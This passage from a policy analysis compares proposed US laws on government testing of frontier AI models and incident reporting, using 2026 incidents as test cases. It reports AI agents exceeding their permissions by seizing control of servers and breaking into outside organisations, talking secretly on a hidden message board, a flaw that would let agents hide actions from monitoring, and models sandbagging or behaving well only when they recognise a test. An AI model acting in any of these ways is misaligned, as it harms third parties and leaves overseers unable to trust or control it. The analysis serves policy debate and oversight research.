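The due date would depend on when OpenAI knew enough to have to report. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, which would make the report due on July 23, two days after the company told the public. But its staff had found on July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. If that counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

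In late May, an internal team had already noticed an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to. Around the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents in unrelated research work found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens, used them to create a repository there, and built a small program on the site to relay web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. Still, a report filed within 72 hours of the team's discovery would have reached the Commerce Department about six weeks before the attack.

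Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is the most likely to have produced that early report. The House text lists attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges" and gives the developer seven days to report them. It exempts behavior "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". ExploitGym was designed to make models attack assigned targets, not OpenAI's own server, so the exemption probably would not apply to the July incidents. It would not apply to the first incidents in May either, because they happened during training on ordinary work. On May 8, an agent that was supposed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into the package server to reach linked files.

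The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the July incident. It counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Anadolu concluded that the incident would not necessarily have activated it. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires a company to have earned $500 million "from such technology in the calendar year preceding". GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in 2025. Unless Homeland Security treated ChatGPT as a whole as the technology, the bill would not cover any new model until the year after its release.

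S. 5601, the bill for Pentagon suppliers, would have given OpenAI 72 hours or seven days if its military contracts were large enough.

California did not consider the hack reportable under state law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) attributes this to the definition of a reportable incident that California shares with New York and Illinois. The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy. The FRONTIER Act keeps the deception clause almost word for word, but removes the need for harm when a developer loses control of a model.

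California receives some information about internal models, including periodic summaries of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The duty to submit these summaries could have covered the prototype, but only if OpenAI had assessed it. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards a company for skipping the assessment or doing it badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

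### Anthropic's models at different stages

Anthropic's four incidents involved two models that it has since released, an early version of a third, and a research model for internal use. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest of the first three cases to April. The fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, according to Anthropic.

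Under Warner's bill, the research model would be in the same position as OpenAI's prototype. The NSA would have received Mythos 5 in May, three weeks before its launch. Opus 4.6 is a harder case because the agency would have received the version Anthropic was about to sell, not the earlier one that broke into a real company. Training between the two versions might have removed the fault or only made it harder to see.

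According to Anthropic, the incidents happened in or around an outside company's test environments. Under the FRONTIER Act, letting such a company evaluate a model is not deployment. Warner's bill has no similar exclusion, so paying a firm in another state to test a model might count as introducing it into commerce. If so, the NSA would see models earlier, but developers would have to wait three weeks before outside testers could start.

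Anthropic's incidents are less clearly reportable than OpenAI's. Anthropic had set no limit on where Claude could look, so it could argue that it never lost control. But IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real. Moran's exemption for evaluations applies only when a model is "not in production deployment", so an attack by a model already on sale would be reportable even in a test designed to elicit hacking.

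Even so, the reports would have come late, because the deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic started looking on July 23 and had found three cases by the next day. Its report would have been due on July 27 under the FRONTIER Act and on July 31 under Moran's proposal, a day after Anthropic published its own account. Officials would have waited more than three months to hear about a break-in from April, and longer for the January case, which Anthropic found only in August. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might have noticed sooner that the test machines were online, if it had checked.

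### Whether tests of related models would have given a warning

Supporters of testing before release can reply that an agency might have recognized the danger by testing similar models earlier, without needing to see every prototype. Sol took part in the attack, which is some evidence for this. One agent using Sol reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

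The UK institute's test in late July also caught models that customers already had. Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, and Sol in one of 35. If a model does this with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the UK rates, ten runs would expose Mythos 5 about 90 percent of the time and Sol about 25 percent. A hundred runs would raise Sol's figure to about 94 percent, though the estimates for Sol are rough because they rest on a single run. An agency with three weeks and plenty of computing power would still have had a good chance of noticing something wrong with either model, if its test allowed the behavior to appear.

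Generalizing from Sol to the prototype is a much bigger step. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, at a time when agents were already using the secret message board. To distinguish Astra from a misbehaving research model in the same family, OpenAI stressed the research model's "different post-training, where much of a model's behavior is shaped". By the same reasoning, good behavior by Sol would have proved little about the prototype. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, never tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in the UK institute's simulated challenges.

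The attack also arose under unusual conditions, with a very large number of agents sharing one server. A careful agency would isolate each agent, which would prevent the cooperation it needed to see. Agencies don't always get to finish their tests, either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration. In the one real trial of early access, US officials had seen Sol's capabilities by late June, and news that they had cleared it for a broad launch came on July 8, the day the agents got out.

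The best early evidence was in OpenAI's own records. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that fed into the prototype and found that serious unauthorized communication between agents had increased during training. It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Someone with these records could have spotted both the increase in unauthorized communication and the poor design of the test. Tests of related models are useful, but they would not have replaced access to the records.

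### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Trigger | Access | Recipient | Deadline | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developer agrees | Model, often with reduced safeguards | CAISI | As agreed | None |
| June order | Developer volunteers a model before release | Model | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before partners get it | None in the order |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Introduction into commerce | Model and weights | NSA | 21 days before | None |
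| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | First release or major change | Model; information on training and tests | NSA | Before release; review takes 30 to 60 days | Can delay release and require fixes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Government request | Weights, code and training data | Energy Department | None fixed | Can block deployment if developer does not cooperate |
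| FRONTIER Act | Incident, internal use or deployment | Reports; verifier's evidence on request | Commerce | 72 hours for incidents; every 3 months for internal use | Can suspend a model over imminent catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | Training onward | Audit by a private firm | Company's board | Hire auditor by December 31 | None for government |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident outside testing | Report; documents by subpoena | Homeland Security | 15 days | Can order a shutdown |
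| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Incident or dangerous ability | Report; records to check compliance | Commerce | 7 days | None stated |
| California SB 53 | Incident, usually with harm; assessment of internal use | Report or summary | State emergency office | 15 days for incidents | None |

Maria Cantwell's framework and the November plan for resident examiners could also reach internal tests, but neither exists as a bill.

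Whether these bills would have covered the July incidents depends mostly on what triggers their requirements. Warner's bill ties access to release, so the NSA would not have seen the prototype even if the bill required access 60 days beforehand instead of 21. For the reporting bills, the definition of an incident usually matters more than the number of days allowed. If the deadlines ran from July 20, every report would have arrived after OpenAI's public announcement. The number of days matters only if the deadlines run from an early alert. If they ran from July 5, the FRONTIER Act's report would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face's servers, Moran's during it, and the Kill Switch Act's a week after it ended.

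The power to stop a model would have made little difference in July. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to "development, deployment, or internal use", according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. OpenAI was also shutting down the prototype's model family on its own. It had done most of this by July 23, the day a report would have been due if the deadline were counted from July 20. On July 29, it turned off one more version that it had missed.

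An early report would have been more useful if officials could then examine the model. Moran's bill would let Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies, so the NSA could have learned about the trouble with OpenAI's research models in early June. But even with Warner's bill also in force, the NSA would have had no right to test the prototype, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

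## Arguments over how much access agencies should have

Of the bills in Congress, only Hawley and Blumenthal's would clearly have let an agency demand OpenAI's prototype before the July attack. Supporters of government testing disagree about whether the government should have that much access to a company's systems, and which agency could safely have it.

### The case for deep and early access

Government agencies know things about threats that companies don't. A developer can measure whether its model breaks into a simulated network, but the NSA may know whether hostile governments already use the same technique, and so whether the model would give them anything new. Secrecy laws keep most of a developer's staff from checking whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile,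 announced a filter they had built together to recognize dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Gottheimer raised the same problem when he noted that private testers lack security clearances.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. After its models broke into real organizations, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back.

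METR's work at Anthropic this autumn is better evidence, because METR could compare what the company published with what the company knew. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

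METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so METR could not show the public most of the reasons for its assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a decent reason to keep them from rivals, and perhaps from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an agency that doesn't sell models.

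Evaluators with deep access have also found faults that tests of a finished model would probably miss. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public got a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

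The companies let these evaluators in voluntarily. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that such arrangements fail without the force of government behind them. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work inside banks by legal authority, and the banks can't make them leave.

The argument for early access depends partly on how fast the danger grows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the July attack did little economic harm. But if he is roughly right, a review that starts three weeks before a sale comes too late, because such a swarm could form during a company's own tests.

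### The case for limited access

President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American AI and has cited the risk of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His adviser David Sacks objects to overzealous testing for much the same reason. If they are right, each extra document an agency can demand could delay a model's release.

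Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, has a different complaint. According to Lau and colleagues, he said in June that the rules for getting a model approved kept changing and that nobody, including officials, knew what they were. Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the matter, but he also knew the officials. He objects to giving officials discretion without settled rules for using it. Congress could address that objection by writing the rules, but this would not satisfy Sacks.

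AI companies also fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors. Government staff can do this too, since people move between government and AI companies. Ball went from the White House to a leading developer, and CAISI briefly had a director who came from Anthropic. To guard against leaks, the pilot at OpenAI had staff accompany the evaluators, who worked on company devices that never left the building. An agency could accept the same terms for examining records and code, as long as the company couldn't use those terms to control what the examiners saw.

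### Would government copies make theft more likely?

American intelligence agencies have lost control of some of their most closely guarded software. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. In 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents on the CIA's hacking tools that an employee had stolen. A model's weights would be at least as tempting to steal, especially those of a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

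How much a second copy adds to the risk depends on how well the first one is protected. If a thief has a probability *p* of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and *q* of stealing them from the agency, and the two are independent, the chance of losing them is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose *p* is 5 percent. If the agency's risk is 1 percent, the total rises to just under 6 percent. If the agency is only as secure as the developer, the total nearly doubles, to 9.75 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside has good estimates of the real ones. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an agency might hold the weights of five companies in one place, so that a single break-in would lose them all.

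Supporters of access can fairly reply that the developers themselves don't protect model weights very well. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. In July OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's own research clusters, even though they weren't trying to steal weights.

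Congress could also use the NSA's expertise without giving the agency sensitive material that it could lose. In November 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA study how foreign governments might steal or sabotage advanced AI and issue guidance on protecting model weights. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA's methods would include visiting facilities and interviewing experts, which would teach the agency a good deal about a developer's defenses.

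The danger of theft is a good argument against giving an agency its own permanent copies of a model. It is a much weaker argument against testing on the developer's machines, although the agency would then have to rely on the developer's logs. Warner's bill leaves open which arrangement to use, and its drafters should probably specify one.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA can use a secret software flaw against foreign networks only while the flaw stays unfixed, which leaves American networks exposed to it too. An agency that tests models with strong hacking abilities will repeatedly face this conflict between using flaws and getting them fixed.

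The government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The rules, which the White House published in 2017, favor disclosure. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest say which option they prefer. A board drawn from several departments settles disagreements, and every year, it reconsiders each flaw that was kept secret.

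The best-known failure came before those rules. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when it learned that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. It warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

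Defenders of the agency can point to its record since then. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit for doing so. In 2015 it had said that it disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is hard to judge because the agency did not say how long it used those flaws before disclosing them.

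AI would strain this process in two ways. It was built for small numbers of flaws. The government reported disclosing 39 in fiscal 2023, and a capable model might find that many in an afternoon. The process also exempts flaws that the government learns of under agreements restricting disclosure, including agreements with private companies. If the contract giving the NSA access to a model contained such a restriction, the flaws the model found might never reach the other agencies.

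Some flaws would be in the model itself. If the NSA found a jailbreak for a popular American model, it could tell the developer or keep the jailbreak to use against foreigners who rely on the model. Warner's bill orders a review of the process, but that review would not settle which of the two the NSA should do.

The NSA's AI Security Center is on the defensive side of the agency, which slightly eases the concern that it would withhold flaws from developers. A legal deadline for telling developers about flaws in their own models would be a stronger safeguard, with exceptions that the intelligence committees could review. Congress could also give the testing to the Energy Department or CAISI and let the NSA advise, though this would make testing somewhat slower and less secret. Without either change, developers would have to trust decisions they are not cleared to see.

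### Access as political leverage

Early in 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Lau and colleagues note that many people read the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic.

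The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

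The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so under either of the bills that rely on it, a company suing the department would have to give its unreleased models to one of the department's own agencies. Critics can find this worrying without assuming that the testers are corrupt, because an official who knows about an unpublished weakness in a model, and when its developer hopes to release it, has leverage to ask the developer for something else.

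In June, the White House told WIRED that Anthropic could restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Two weeks later, the government accepted much less. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model".

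Officials applied this pressure through export controls and contracts, which they would still have had if they had never seen an unreleased model. The NSA, which is part of the department, reportedly kept using Claude Mythos under a waiver despite the dispute. Refusing agencies test access would leave most of the government's leverage in place but make officials less well informed when they use it.

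The effect of giving agencies access depends on the powers that come with it. The risk is greatest under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, because the NSA's recommendations would generally be binding and there is no known way to appeal them. Anthropic accepted in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", a request its own experience supports.

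### Delay, defenders and smaller companies

Delaying a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defense or ordinary work. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued the government in June, claiming that the controls on Anthropic's models caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada.

But defenders can get access to a model while its public launch is delayed. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't release one generally until June. In between, it gave them to selected organizations to strengthen their defenses. In a reply to a critic that thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that many companies secured their systems in that time, and that Anthropic probably gave up a good part of its lead over competitors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the June order tries to make the same sequence standard.

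The weak point is choosing which defenders get access. In July, Hugging Face urgently needed a capable model, and the commercial models refused its requests. A list of trusted partners drawn up in advance will always leave out someone who turns out to need the model, most likely a small organization.

Review could also favor large developers. If it requires a few specialists and lawyers, a company with billions in revenue can easily hire them, while a start-up may have to put off hiring engineers. The usual remedy is to require review only above a threshold. Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development, according to Quartz (2026). Its computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the revenue and spending test would exempt start-ups.

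That hasn't persuaded people who suspect Anthropic's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, accuses Amodei of designing a system that would rely on evaluators with ties to his company and its backers. Karpf, who wants more government enforcement, argues that a mandate would burden Anthropic less than its rivals because Anthropic already does the testing it would require of others. He may be right about the advantage, but any safety rule would favor a company that had adopted it early. A better way to judge the rule is by whether it would catch something dangerous and whether someone other than Anthropic writes the details.

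### Open-weight models

The case for giving agencies access before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. However, the administration's framework leaves out open models.

In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, urged the administration to preserve access to open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that depend on cheap Chinese models. Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and others. Lau and colleagues report that it cited the use of GLM-5.2 to contain the July break-in as proof that defenders need open tools. This is a good example of the value of a model that was already available, but it offers little evidence on whether someone should have tested the model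 first.

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed, but does not support a categorical ban on open weights. Congress could enforce a testing requirement against American developers but not Chinese ones, so an American company might have to wait for a review while a Chinese competitor published a similar model.

Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk. It would protect agencies from hidden flaws in those models but would not stop an attacker from downloading one.

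An agency can still test a foreign model within days of its publication, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, and warn defenders what to expect. Mandatory review of American open models would be useful mainly if those models were ahead of the Chinese ones, because holding back an American model would prevent very little if an equally capable Chinese model were already public.

### Models that recognize a test

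All of this assumes that testing a model shows how it will behave. METR (2026) questioned that assumption in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model might have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

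A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A person might also instruct the model to do badly. An agency therefore has to consider that the developer, or one employee, could have prepared the model to do badly on the test.

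A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a good result. Suppose that one model in ten would attack outsiders given the chance, that harmless models always pass, and that a dangerous model passes with probability *m*. The chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, *m* is 0.1, and a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test 80 percent of the time and behaves safely whenever it does. Then *m* is 0.82, and the chance is about 8 percent, only slightly below the original estimate of 10 percent.

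Bad behavior is also hard to interpret. In this summer's replays, some models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. That might mean they would not have harmed real people, or that they were using the simulation as an excuse.

More realistic tests would help, and Anthropic describes improvements of this kind in its recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. But the company admits that its ways of measuring a model's awareness of being tested are imperfect. Testers with a model's weights can also use two methods that are unavailable to an agency that can only send questions. The first is to suppress the internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, according to its 2025 system card. The second is to train the model further,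 which can bring out abilities it has been hiding.

METR's October review gives the clearest picture of what outsiders can currently conclude. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They did not credit the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

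Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This fairly light look at private records changed their view of the safeguards, which supports giving agencies access to records as well as models. Their main reason for reassurance will also stop applying as models improve.

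The most useful records for an agency are probably those of ordinary internal work, where the model's inputs look less like a test, but these are also the records companies least want to share.

### What developers and employees propose

Over the year, Anthropic has moved toward supporting more government power. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed extending that power to training a model and running it internally. Agencies, or private organizations they license, would carry out the tests.

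The outline would let states set stricter rules, unlike the weaker draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. Companies that complied would still be liable in court for harm they caused. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the outline as a minimum for legislation. But it is not a bill, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it will stop promoting the weaker text. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside the company.

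Anthropic has started some of this voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. The company also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for the law.

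OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September that the industry needs "to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for regulation, published in June, gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

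Many employees want more than their companies have offered. On July 28, more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms wrote in a public letter that society might need "the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight. Lau and colleagues also describe a petition, with more than 1,100 signatures from those four companies, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Such tools would need a way to verify what companies are training, which tests before release can't provide.

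David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn, saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his argument that laws and specific rules will not fix this without a change in the companies' culture. An agency with a legal right to records would face the same difficulty. A company that resented the examiners could answer every request without volunteering anything, and the examiners would need people like Robinson to tell them what to ask for.
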